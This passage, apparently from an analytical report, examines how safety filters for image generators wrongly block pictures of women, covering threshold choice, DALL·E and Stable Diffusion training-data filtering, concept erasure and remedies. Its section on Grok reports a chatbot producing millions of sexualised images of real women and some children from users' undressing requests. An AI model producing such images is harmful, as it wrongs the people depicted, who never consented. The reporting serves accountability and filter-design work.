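Long's argument is strongest for ambiguous pictures. The organisers had only stride as evidence, but a filter has the whole picture, and a better classifier can shrink the gap in false positive rates without separate thresholds. If precision in the example rose to 95%, those rates would fall to 0.10% and 0.02%. When clear pictures of a woman and a man show the same pose, clothing and amount of skin, a higher base rate for women is a poor reason to block only the woman's.

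An auditor can check how much base rates contribute by comparing false positive rates for women and men within groups of similar pictures, such as standing adults in one-piece swimsuits. If the gap disappears, the mix of pictures was probably responsible. Chouldechova adjusted the COMPAS data in a similar way. Among defendants who were not rearrested, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, criminal record and the seriousness of the charge reduced that ratio to 1.7.

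### One threshold for an overall error rate

An operator may set a filter's threshold so that the filter blocks no more than 1% of the harmless pictures in a mixed test set. If 20% of those pictures show women, the filter could block 4.2% of them and 0.2% of the rest, and still block exactly 1% overall. This gap is easier to overlook when the test set includes landscapes and pictures of food, which classifiers seldom flag.

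The threshold doesn't create a difference in scores, but it determines how large the difference in blocks becomes. Suppose that scores for harmless pictures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, centred on 0.3 for women and 0.2 for men:

| Threshold | Harmless pictures of women blocked | Harmless pictures of men blocked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 7 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.13% | 17 to 1 |
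| 0.6 | 0.13% | 0.003% | 43 to 1 |

A modest shift in scores can produce a very large ratio because only the highest scores lead to blocks. Under the same assumption about the shape of the scores, the rates that Leu and colleagues measured on web photographs correspond to a shift of 1.6 standard deviations for the LAION classifier, 0.6 for NSFW-CNN and 0.1 for the Stable Diffusion checker. These figures are rough because real scores may not follow this pattern, but they compare strict and lenient classifiers more fairly than the ratios do.

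With saved scores, an auditor can find the threshold at which the filter blocks, say, 1% of harmless pictures of women and the threshold at which it blocks 1% of harmless pictures of men, then compare the share of rule-breaking pictures it misses at each. If the miss rates are similar, the classifier ranks pictures equally well within each sex but gives pictures of women higher scores, so a shared threshold blocks more harmless pictures of women. If the filter misses many more rule-breaking pictures of women, it is worse at telling them from harmless pictures of women, and changing the threshold won't fix that.

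More than one of these signs can appear in the same filter:

| Cause | Test | Sign that the cause is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Web data that link women with sex | Change only the apparent sex of the face | Similarity to sexual words rises with a woman's face |
| Skewed or inherited labels | Compare errors with the labelling tool's, then relabel and retrain | The two share far more errors than unrelated classifiers do, and the gap shrinks after relabelling |
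| Different base rates | Compare pictures with the same pose, clothing and exposure | The gap disappears among similar pictures, and precision is equal for both sexes |
| One threshold for an overall error rate | Calculate both error rates for each sex at every threshold | Separate thresholds equalise false positives and leave similar miss rates |

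## Filters on training data and who the model then draws

Developers can also use a classifier to filter training data. If it wrongly flags images of women more often than images of men, a generator trained on the filtered data may draw women less often or in fewer kinds of scene.

### DALL·E 2

In 2022 OpenAI described how it filtered the training data for DALL·E 2, an image generator trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. The company built classifiers for graphic violence and sexual content, starting with a few hundred examples and counterexamples of each. To reduce false positives, people then labelled pictures that a classifier had flagged at a very strict setting, most of which were harmless. They also labelled pictures resembling rule-breaking ones it had missed, so that it would miss fewer.

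For the final run, OpenAI set the thresholds to catch as much forbidden material as possible, even if that meant removing many harmless pictures. It reasoned that developers can train a model on more pictures later but can't easily make it forget what it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures broke no rule, so the false positive rate was between 2.5% and 5%. In a dataset of 200 million pictures, the filters would remove more than 5 million harmless ones.

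To test the filters' effect on a generator, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier model, with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. The filtered copy drew less explicit material, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy drew more men than women, and the filtered copy drew almost only men.

OpenAI then counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. This confirms that the filters removed a larger share of the pictures of women, but not that they made more mistakes on women, because a caption doesn't show whether the removed picture broke the rule.

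The difference between 14% and 6% also looks too small to explain the CEO pictures. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, women's share would have fallen only from 50% to 48%. The filters may have removed a much larger share of the pictures of women in offices, or GLIDE may have exaggerated a small shift in its data. OpenAI didn't publish how many captions mention both women and chief executives, or how many CEO pictures it looked at, so we can't tell which.

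### Reweighting what is left

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. Its example is a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. A filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats, so of every 100 original pictures, 12.5 dogs and 25 cats remain. A generator trained on these would draw too many cats. The developer can fix this by doubling the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) for each dog picture, which has the same effect as showing the generator every dog picture twice.

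In a real dataset, nobody knows in advance which kinds of picture the filter has thinned out. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier on equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and filtered datasets, and had it estimate which of the two each picture came from. The weight of a picture is:

weight = P(unfiltered) / P(filtered)

P(unfiltered) is the estimated probability that the picture came from the unfiltered dataset, and P(filtered) is 1 minus that. If P(unfiltered) is 0.8, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. Such pictures are four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data, so each remaining one counts four times.

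The same formula solves the cat and dog problem:

| | Dogs | Cats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the unfiltered data | 50% | 50% |
| Share of the filtered data | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| P(unfiltered) | 50 / (50 + 33.3) = 0.60 | 50 / (50 + 66.7) = 0.43 |
| Weight | 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5 | 0.43 / 0.57 = 0.75 |

A dog now counts twice as much as a cat, and the 12.5 dogs and 25 cats carry equal weight in total.

The method works only if the second classifier is fairly crude. Every picture that survives the filter is in both datasets, so a classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give all the survivors the same weight, and the imbalance would remain. OpenAI used a very simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model so that it could detect broad categories, such as dogs, but not predict which particular dogs the filter would remove.

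After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within 1% of their original values, one slightly lower and the other slightly higher. OpenAI's post doesn't make clear which was which, because it first gives the original reductions as 14% for "woman" and 6% for "man", then lists the words in the opposite order beside the same two figures when it reports the result. Reweighting also reduced the change in frequency for most other words OpenAI checked. After further training with the weights, the filtered GLIDE behaved much more like the unfiltered one.

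Reweighting undoes only the bias that the filter adds. Its target was the model trained on unfiltered data, which already drew more men than women as chief executives.

Reweighting also can't bring back a kind of picture that the filter has removed completely, since there is nothing left to weight. Suppose a filter removes every picture of a woman in a leotard and keeps the women in coats. Reweighting can restore the word "woman" to its original frequency, but all the women will be wearing coats. If ten leotard pictures survive out of 1,000, a weight of 100 makes up the number, but the model still trains on only ten different pictures. It could also lead the model to copy them, because a very high weight acts much like duplication, and OpenAI found that its models sometimes copied training pictures that had many near-duplicates in the data.

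### DALL·E 3's looser filter

For DALL·E 3, released in 2023, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters on sexual and violent training images and added narrower ones for categories it considered especially important, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. OpenAI wrote that it had "lowered the threshold" of the broad filters, meaning that they removed fewer images. It said it did this to enlarge the training dataset and to reduce the model's bias against drawing women, who were over-represented in the images that the sexual filter had removed.

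This is a better remedy than reweighting for the leotard problem, because the pictures stay in the data. But OpenAI published no word counts for the new filters, so nobody outside the company can check how much of the gap they closed.

When a prompt left the details open, DALL·E 3 tended to draw people who were white, young and female. OpenAI says DALL·E 2 had a similar tendency, so the tendency can't be attributed to the looser filter. It does rule out a general shortage of women in DALL·E 3's output, but a generator can draw plenty of young women and still have few examples of older women or female athletes.

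### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI similarly changed its mind, but in public and much faster. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, it used LAION's NSFW detector to remove adult content from the training data. According to Fortune (2022), the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that it had to choose between preventing pictures of children and preventing pornographic pictures. A generator that has learned to draw both may be able to combine them.

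The filter removed far more than pornography. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledges that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Version 2.0 was better at buildings, interiors and landscapes, but users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Within weeks, the company relaxed the filter to reduce false positives and released version 2.1, which it had trained further on the larger set of pictures.

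Microsoft's catalogue page for Stable Diffusion 2.1 lists the detector's original cut-off as 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which it calls conservative, and the cut-off for the additional training as 0.98. The first filter therefore discarded pictures that the detector rated 90% likely to be safe.

Stability AI didn't report how many of the people removed were women, but there is a strong hint in the Leu audit. The detector appears to be the LAION classifier, which at a cut-off of 0.7 flagged nearly a fifth of the harmless photographs of women in one of the audit's collections, but hardly any of those of men. Version 2.0 used a cut-off of 0.1, which can only flag more. If the training pictures resembled that collection, the filter removed at least as large a share of the harmless pictures of women.

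### Safer versions and their gender balance

If filtering removed so many images of women, later versions of Stable Diffusion might draw women less often. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared versions 1.5, 2.1 and the later XL. The training data for 1.5 had no NSFW filter, and Stability AI hasn't described XL's training data in detail.

Newer versions of Stable Diffusion produced fewer unsafe pictures, as judged by its safety checker. Researchers gave each version 1,334 prompts likely to produce unsafe pictures, most of them sexual. The checker flagged 20.9% of the pictures from version 1.5, 14.4% from 2.1 and 11.3% from XL.

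Gender bias in pictures of occupations grew over the same period. Wu and colleagues requested 50 pictures for each of ten occupations and measured how far the results were from an even split:

deviation = (|share of women − 0.5| + |share of men − 0.5|) / 2

The deviation is 0 for an even split and 0.5 if everyone has the same perceived gender. The average rose from 0.417 in version 1.5 to 0.456 in 2.1 and 0.490 in XL. Cooks, for example, went from 55% men to 72% and then 100%. In XL, eight of the ten occupations had images of only one perceived gender.

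This measure can't show whether women disappeared, because it also rises when the last male housekeeper does. The published figures can be used to calculate the share of women directly. Averaged over the ten occupations and ten further prompts about traits, such as "emotional person", women made up about 43% of the people in version 1.5, 35% in 2.1 and 39% in XL. (A few of the published entries are inconsistent, but correcting them would move these averages by no more than a point.)

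We would expect the drop in 2.1 if the filter had disproportionately removed images of women. But two-thirds of the drop comes from three prompts, "emotional person", "exotic person" and "attractive person". The share of women for "emotional person" fell from 87% to 19% in 2.1, then rose to 66% in XL, which looks more like instability than a steady effect of filtering. Pictures of chief executives moved the other way, from 98% men in 1.5 to 91% in 2.1, but that is a change from one woman to four.

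Version 2.1 also had a new text encoder, the component that interprets the prompt. The new encoder could have changed whom the model drew for "emotional person" even if the training pictures had stayed the same. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the filter's effect the way OpenAI's comparison of two copies of GLIDE did.

### Removing nudity from a finished model

Retraining a generator on filtered data takes a great deal of computing power, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 could still draw nudity afterwards. Researchers have therefore developed ways to edit a trained generator so that it no longer draws a given concept. This editing, called concept erasure or unlearning, has gender effects of its own.

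*Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that almost all the pictures Stable Diffusion generates for "nudity" show female bodies, so erasing that concept mainly erases female content. Male nudity may survive the edit, in which case miss rates would differ by gender. If the model also links "woman" closely with "nudity", the edit could damage harmless pictures of women too.

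Some methods go further and damage pictures of bodies in general. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) compared how much each method affected body parts it was supposed to leave alone. SalUn, which learns what to erase from a set of unsafe pictures, did worst, and the edited model came to treat the whole human body as nudity. This could hinder a user who wants a picture of a swimmer or a dancer as much as a strict output filter would, but the service would return a poor picture instead of an error.

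A medium setting of SLD did best on this test. SLD leaves the model unchanged and steers each picture away from unwanted content. Stronger settings removed more nudity, but the pictures got worse and matched their prompts less well.

Erasure can also change who appears in ordinary pictures. *Fairness Implications of Machine Unlearning* found that some methods for removing NSFW content amplified existing biases by up to six times, though even a sixfold increase may be small if the original gap was tiny. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for concept erasure, found that some methods increased gender and ethnicity bias compared with the original model. Because only some methods had this effect, an auditor would have to test the particular edit by running prompts such as "a dancer" or "a doctor" with the same seeds before and after it and counting the women and men.

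### Filtering out children

A developer can also choose Mostaque's other option and remove children from the training data. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) mainly tested whether this prevents abuse, and concluded that current methods offer limited protection. They also examined the filter's other effects, including how it changed the way the models drew adult women.

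The researchers trained generators from scratch on two datasets, with and without the filter: Google Conceptual Captions, which the Leu audit also used, and LAION-Face, which contains only pictures with a detectable face. They prompted each model with "woman", "mother" and "playground" 50 times, using the same seeds, and had people judge the results.

On both collections, the filtered models drew mothers who looked older. On LAION-Face, they also drew women and mothers more often as paintings or other stylised images, and they drew playgrounds poorly. Most playground pictures in a collection of faces show children, so the filter had removed most of the playgrounds as well. A standard measure of overall picture quality barely reflected these changes.

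Some of these changes could come from the detector mistaking young women for children, and some from correctly removing pictures of children that also showed their mother or a swing. To separate the two, Creţu and colleagues trained more models on data filtered by detectors that made far fewer false positives. With LAION-Face, the models no longer drew mothers as significantly older or women as significantly more stylised, which suggests that false positives had caused at least part of the change. But with 50 pictures per prompt, the comparison could have missed a smaller effect. With Google Conceptual Captions, the more accurate filter had new side effects, as playgrounds became less common and mothers more stylised.

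Creţu and colleagues expect larger datasets to solve only part of the problem. With billions of pictures, enough images of playgrounds would remain after filtering for the model to learn what a playground looks like. But if the filter removes 30% of the pictures of young mothers and 5% of those of older mothers, the mothers who remain will be older on average than in the unfiltered data, whatever the size of the dataset.

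### Quality filters

Filters that match pictures to captions also change the balance of who appears in training data. Developers who collect pictures from the web usually apply one alongside safety filters, discarding pictures whose captions don't match them. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited a common filter of this kind on CommonPool, a public collection. It uses CLIP to score the similarity between each picture and its caption, and keeps the top 30%. The researchers ran it on 12.8 million pairs that remained after an NSFW filter had removed others. They didn't audit the NSFW filter, so their results don't measure its error rates.

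Hong and colleagues used Amazon Rekognition on a sample of 100,000 pictures to find the roughly 11,000 with exactly one face and to label each person's perceived gender. There were 42.1% more men than women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, because men's pictures passed more often, by 3.8 percentage points. Software that labels gender makes mistakes, so the researchers repeated the comparison by matching faces to a database of people who had stated their own gender. On those labels, 608 of 2,444 pictures of women (25%) and 847 of 3,070 pictures of men (28%) passed, which raised the surplus of men from 26% to 39%. A difference that large in pass rates would arise by chance only about once in 40 tests.

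Among people under 20, female faces were more common than male faces and passed the filter more often, but above 20 the pattern reversed, and older women passed at low rates. A generator would therefore be trained on images in which the women are younger on average than the men, even before a filter for sexual content removed anything.

Results by caption differed from results by face. The filter passed 61% of pairs whose captions contained "woman" or "women", twice the overall rate, possibly because it favours English captions. That figure doesn't show how results varied with other words. Captions mentioning gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed less often than those with other identity words. Captions with "Asian", "Latina" or similar words passed more often when they also mentioned women, while those with "career" or "technology" passed more often when they also mentioned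 men.

### Auditing a data filter by caption counts

OpenAI counted its keywords in hundreds of millions of captions in a few minutes. To do the same, an auditor needs the captions from before and after filtering, and preferably the classifier's score for every picture, so they can repeat the count at other thresholds.

The auditor should choose the search words before seeing any results. The list should include pairs such as "woman" and "man" or "actress" and "actor", and combinations of these words with the scenes most at risk of being wrongly filtered, such as dancing, swimming and medical care. "Girl" and "boy" should be counted separately from the adult words, because rules about children may be stricter. The search should match whole words, or a search for "man" will also find "woman" and "Germany".

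For each word, the auditor then calculates the share of pictures captioned with it that the filter removed. This differs from the change in the word's share of all captions. If the filter removes 5% of all pictures and 14% of those captioned "woman", the word's share of captions falls by 9.5%, so the report should state which figure it gives.

Next, people should judge a random sample of the removed pictures for each word against the written rule. Without this step, the auditor can't tell a biased classifier from a dataset with more sexualised pictures of women. In this invented example, they judge 500 removed pictures for each row, and the last column is calculated on the assumption that everything the filter kept was harmless.

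| Words in the caption | Before | After | Removed | Removed pictures that were harmless | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1,000,000 | 860,000 | 14% | 60% | 8.9% |
| Man | 1,000,000 | 940,000 | 6% | 60% | 3.7% |
| Woman, dancer | 20,000 | 12,000 | 40% | 90% | 37.5% |
| Man, dancer | 10,000 | 9,000 | 10% | 90% | 9.1% |

For "woman", the filter removed 140,000 pictures, of which 60%, or 84,000, were harmless. It kept another 860,000 harmless pictures, so it removed 8.9% of all the harmless ones. The gap between women and men in this rate is about 5 points overall but 28 points among dancers, whose pictures are too few to affect the overall figure much.

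Many pictures of women have captions that never mention a woman, so the auditor should also label the people in a random sample of pictures and compare how many pass the filter, as Hong and colleagues did. If the developer reweights the data after filtering, the auditor should repeat the word counts with the weights and also report the unweighted number of pictures left. In the example, a weight of about 1.7 would bring the 12,000 remaining female dancers back to the original 20,000. If only 40 had remained, a weight of 500 would produce the same total, but the generator would still have only 40 pictures to learn from.

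## Reducing wrongful blocks without letting harm through

An operator can reduce wrongful blocks of women by retraining the classifier, moving its threshold or changing what happens after a flag. Each of these changes can also let through more harmful pictures, including sexual deepfakes, most of which depict women.

### The case for strict filters

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly from its own X account. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from that account in the nine days from 31 December, up from about 312,000 in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million,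 were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, checked a random sample of 20,000 Grok images and classed about 65% as sexualised, which scales up to more than three million sexualised images in 11 days. According to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, almost two million of these showed women. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. AI Forensics, a non-profit, found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images it examined, and Computer Weekly reports that 81% of those people appeared to be women.

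X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January 2026. About a week later it said that nobody could use the Grok account to make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Ofcom, Britain's online-safety regulator, had by then opened a formal investigation of X. It welcomed the new limits but kept the case open (Ofcom, 2026). As of October, it had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had made no provisional finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The European Commission's investigation was also undecided in early December, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, called it a test of whether the EU can enforce its existing rules.

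In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against the spread of illegal intimate images. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that an EU ban took effect on 2 December. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the text, which covers AI systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. A provider can break the law without intending such images if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The quoted provisions do not penalise providers for blocking harmless images, so a cautious company has a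 strong reason to lower its blocking thresholds.

### Where strictness and access conflict

The case against strict filters is that they remove women from art, sport and medicine. A dance teacher can't make her poster, and a clinic can't illustrate a breast examination. Even a filter that works as intended can block a medical picture that a nurse needs. When early users of DALL·E 3 got pictures with nudity in a medical context, OpenAI counted these as policy violations and used them to improve the system.

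The Grok episode is a weaker argument against allowing the dance teacher's request than it first appears. The images did harm because the women were real and hadn't agreed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted an image as sexualised if, among other things, it showed somebody in underwear or swimwear. That definition is sensible for studying edited photographs of these women, but a filter built on it would block every picture of a swimmer in swimwear. X's rule about revealing clothing was too narrow. Conger and colleagues found that, after X introduced it, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of women in leotards. A classifier that measures exposed skin may give the same score to a real woman edited into a leotard and an imaginary gymnast, although only the real woman has been wronged.

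Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and notes that X's annual risk reports to the EU never assessed Grok. Its problem was therefore more than a threshold set slightly too high. A company can strictly limit edits to photographs of real people without being strict about generated images of imaginary dancers.

Reducing wrongful blocks conflicts with preventing harm when the system can't tell a harmless request from a harmful one. A dancer's photograph looks the same to the system whether she or a stranger uploads it. An imaginary adult may look underage. A prompt about nobody in particular can also produce a real person's likeness. In the early trial of DALL·E 3, the model occasionally drew public figures whom the user hadn't named.

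### More harmless pictures near the boundary

A classifier learns the boundary between allowed and blocked pictures mainly from examples near that boundary. If most of its training pictures of women in leotards or hospital gowns are labelled "racy", it may treat the clothes, or the women, as evidence that a picture is racy. The developer can collect harmless pictures that the current version flags, have people label them against the written rule, and retrain the classifier on them.

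A training set might contain 4,000 racy and 6,000 harmless pictures of women, and 1,000 racy and 9,000 harmless pictures of men. Adding 30,000 harmless pictures of women would make 10% of the pictures of each sex racy, so a woman's presence alone would no longer predict the label.

Which pictures a classifier is trained on matters more than how many. Cleaning the labels of DALL·E 3's racy-picture classifier roughly halved its false positives. When OpenAI then added more cleaned data, the false positive rate on its main test set rose slightly, from 9.6% to 10.6%, while detection on pictures from early users improved from 89.8% to 92.5%. New pictures also help most with similar scenes. The classifiers that Riccio and colleagues retrained on art still flagged about 40% of the art that platforms had removed, so adding a thousand ballet pictures may do little to prevent wrongful blocks of breastfeeding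 pictures.

If the developer adds only harmless pictures to the training data, the classifier may learn that women in leotards are always acceptable and start missing explicit pictures of them. The new examples should also include rule-breaking pictures from the same scenes, and the developer should compare miss rates before and after retraining.

### Matched pictures that differ only in gender

Matched pairs attack the same problem more directly. The developer trains on pairs with the same pose, clothing and setting, one showing a woman and the other a man, and penalises the classifier for scoring them differently:

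training loss = classification error + λ × (score for the woman − score for the man)²

The number λ sets how much the difference counts. At zero, the pairs only serve as extra examples. If λ is very large, the classifier can do well by giving every picture the same score, which eliminates the difference but leaves the classifier unable to tell harmful pictures from harmless ones.

OpenAI used a similar idea against a different false cue. Its classifier was missing pictures with one small offensive area, so the company took harmless pictures and covered a fifth of each with a patch from a racy one. Training on these alone would have taught the classifier to look for pasted patches, so OpenAI also made a second copy of each picture with a harmless patch in the same place. The classifier then caught 41 of 64 difficult pictures (64%), up from 31 (48%), while its false positive rate on the main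 test set barely changed (10.6% to 10.4%). If a patch appears equally often in racy and harmless pictures, its presence doesn't help the classifier tell them apart, and the same should be true of a woman's face if it appears equally often in both.

Gender is harder to isolate than a patch because edited pairs may also differ in makeup or the fit of the clothes. Both pictures in a pair must also have the same correct label. If the operator bans bare chests only for women, a bare-chested pair has just one forbidden picture, and penalizing the classifier for treating the two differently would train it to break that rule.

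### Separate thresholds by type of request

If a classifier's score is a reliable estimate of the probability p that a picture breaks the rule, the best threshold depends only on how bad the two errors are. Let M be the harm of a miss and W the harm of a wrongful block. Blocking is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × W, which means when:

p > W / (W + M)

If a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold is 20%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. A slightly too revealing picture of an imaginary adult might be closer to the first case, and a sexual picture of a real colleague closer to the second.

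| Request | What a miss can do | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Text prompt for an imaginary adult | Shows more of an imaginary body than the rules allow | High |
| Real photograph, with an edit that exposes nothing new | Little that the photograph didn't already do | High |
| Real photograph, with an edit to clothes or body | Creates a sexual picture of someone who hasn't agreed | Low |
| Anyone who may be a child | Creates a sexualised picture of a child | Very low |

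The new EU ban makes similar distinctions. Its provision on adults applies only to identifiable people, and it exempts edits that neither increase the exposure of intimate parts nor alter sexually explicit activities. So it may not cover many of January's bikini pictures, which exposed no intimate parts. An operator that wants to stop those needs its own, stricter rule for edits.

How well this approach works depends on how accurately the operator sorts requests. In the early DALL·E 3 trial, about 3,500 images from more than 100,000 requests contained public figures. OpenAI responded by adding an output classifier to detect them, but no such classifier could recognise every private person. The operator can treat any upload that shows a person as a photograph of somebody real, which is safer but still applies the strict threshold to the dancer editing her own picture.

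### Separate thresholds by gender

An operator could also set a separate threshold for each sex so that the false positive rates match. In the earlier example of scores centred on 0.3 for women and 0.2 for men, thresholds of 0.53 and 0.43 would block 1% of harmless pictures of each sex.

Setting separate thresholds for women and men requires software to decide the sex of everyone in a picture before the filter can apply one. A woman whom the software mistakes for a man gets the stricter threshold. There is no obvious threshold for a picture of a couple, a non-binary person, or a torso without a face. The more lenient threshold for women will also miss more sexual pictures of them, unless their rule-breaking pictures score higher than men's by as much as their acceptable pictures do. Missing such pictures is particularly dangerous when they are edits of real photographs.

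The legal objection is that the operator would openly apply different rules by sex, which discrimination law in many countries restricts in services to the public. It is unclear how that law would apply here, because the threshold depends on the sex of the person in the picture, and a man who asks for a picture of a woman gets the same treatment as a woman who does. A shared threshold also carries some legal risk, since it could disadvantage women if they are more likely to request pictures of women. Because of these problems, gender labels are better used to test the filter than to run it. The operator can use them to measure the gap and then retrain a classifier that never receives them.

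### Models that read context

A model that follows a written policy can use contextual cues such as a stethoscope or a ballet barre. It can also apply one policy to photo edits and another to images of imaginary people without being retrained.

Bao and colleagues built such a system, VMODA, which first sharpens the picture and zooms in on people and objects. A vision-language model checks the whole picture and the enlarged parts against the rules. If it finds no violation, it describes the picture several times in increasing depth, and a language model checks the descriptions for implied meanings. Accuracy improved by up to 54.3% over existing methods, but accuracy combines misses with wrongful blocks, so this doesn't show that VMODA would block fewer harmless pictures of women. Searching every picture for innuendo could even lead it to block more of them.

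The monitor in OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 is also a model of this kind. In tests with prompts designed to produce forbidden sexual pictures, 0.52% of prompts got an unsafe picture past the checks, down from 2.07% in version 2.0. These percentages are consistent with a drop from four misses to one on a set of 193 prompts, which could easily be chance. OpenAI attributes recent improvements partly to new training based on feedback, but their effect on wrongful blocks is unknown.

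A stated medical or artistic purpose can also mislead a model, because it comes from the person who wants the picture. The model has to treat it as evidence, not proof. A developer can test for both wrongful blocks and missed violations by attaching the same stated purpose to harmless and rule-breaking pictures and checking how the model's decisions change.

### Redrawing a picture instead of blocking it

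Sometimes a filter correctly flags a picture that the generator made from an innocent prompt. Blocking it leaves the user without a picture because of the generator's mistake. OpenAI found that an early version of DALL·E 3 occasionally produced suggestive pictures from innocent prompts, including one for a leisurely picnic in the park and another for a woman called Sarah with her mouth open in shock. This happened across genders but was most noticeable in pictures of women.

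OpenAI's answer was to draw the picture again. When the output classifier flags a picture as racy, the system sends the prompt back to DALL·E 3 with a special flag. DALL·E 3 is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step. The flag turns on classifier guidance, a method that lets a classifier influence those steps. In its usual form, steering away from a category works like this:

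new direction = usual direction − w × ∇ log P(racy | picture)

The last term is the change to the picture that would raise its racy score fastest. Subtracting it at every step pushes the picture toward a lower score, and w sets the strength of that push. In borderline cases, the result can be much the same scene with less suggestive clothing or posture.

After the fix, 0.7% of pictures generated from prompts chosen to provoke the problem were still racy. OpenAI didn't report the rate before the fix, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It also didn't report separate rates for women and men. Its evaluations used classifiers to grade the pictures. If the same classifier also guided the image generation, the 0.7% partly measures how well the generator learned to produce pictures that the classifier rates as acceptable.

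Redrawing can also hide bias, because a wrongly flagged picture no longer produces an error. If the classifier reacts to women's faces, the guidance could change the face. Rewriting the prompt carries a similar risk, since a third of the safer versions in *OVERT* lost their original meaning. The operator should save the original and redrawn pictures, count redraws separately for women and men, and have raters check whether the redrawn one still matches the request.

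Producing a milder picture instead of refusing works best when the person depicted is imaginary. When a user asks for an image of a colleague undressed, the service should refuse, because she may not have agreed to a milder picture either.

### What current moderation tools catch

Most of these remedies depend on a classifier that can tell harmless pictures from forbidden ones. In October 2026, *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* reported how well three widely available tools performed on 1,500 generated pictures that people had rated. The last column below is calculated from the published percentages, which imply that about 184 of the pictures were sexual.

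| Tool | Flags that were correct (precision) | Sexual pictures missed | Other pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 98.2% | 69.6% | 0.1% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 64.7% | 29.3% | 5% |
| Google's ShieldGemma | 10.0% | 79.9% | 25% |

OpenAI's tool was almost never wrong when it flagged a picture, but it missed more than two-thirds of the sexual ones. Many of these misses come from the threshold of 0.5. The tool scored a sexual picture higher than a non-sexual one 92% of the time, so a lower threshold would catch many more. ShieldGemma did no better than chance on the same measure, but it did fairly well in *KidsNanny*, so the instructions or settings may explain the poor result.

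The results also depend on whether suggestive pictures count as sexual. Raters called a picture "mild" if, for example, the pose or clothing could seem suggestive but nobody was nude, and the table counts these pictures as sexual. Judging by the published figures, there were about 60 of them, and Rekognition flagged about 29 while OpenAI's tool flagged one. If they are counted as harmless instead, Rekognition's precision drops to 50.2%. The choice of tool matters a great deal for these pictures, which are the kind at issue in complaints about leotards and party dresses.

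None of these figures is broken down by gender. A language model wrote deliberately crude prompts for most of the pictures, and all eight raters were Greek, so the rates may not hold for ordinary requests. For the Grok estimate, Conger and colleagues used one model to find women and another to judge whether an image was sexual, and their article links to OpenAI's moderation guide. If the second model was OpenAI's moderation model, these rates make the estimate of 1.8 million more likely to be too low than too high.

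### Choosing between a smaller gap and fewer misses

In this invented example, an operator considers raising a threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. The test set has 100,000 harmless pictures of each sex, plus 2,000 rule-breaking pictures of women and 500 of men.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless pictures of women blocked | 3,000 (3.0%) | 1,200 (1.2%) |
| Harmless pictures of men blocked | 1,000 (1.0%) | 300 (0.3%) |
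| Gender gap | 2.0 points | 0.9 points |
| Rule-breaking pictures of women missed | 100 (5%) | 240 (12%) |
| Rule-breaking pictures of men missed | 25 (5%) | 60 (12%) |

The higher threshold prevents 2,500 wrongful blocks and adds 175 misses, or one extra miss for about every 14 wrongful blocks it prevents. The threshold is worth raising only if a miss is less than about 14 times as bad as a wrongful block.

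For text prompts about imaginary adults, the operator might judge a miss five times as bad as a wrongful block. The extra misses then count as 875 wrongful blocks, well below the 2,500 prevented, so 0.6 is better. For edits to photographs of real people, a miss might be 100 times as bad. The extra misses would then count as 17,500 wrongful blocks, so the operator should keep 0.5 or go lower. The choice also depends on how common rule-breaking pictures are. If they were ten times as common, moving to 0.6 would prevent fewer than two wrongful blocks for each extra miss.

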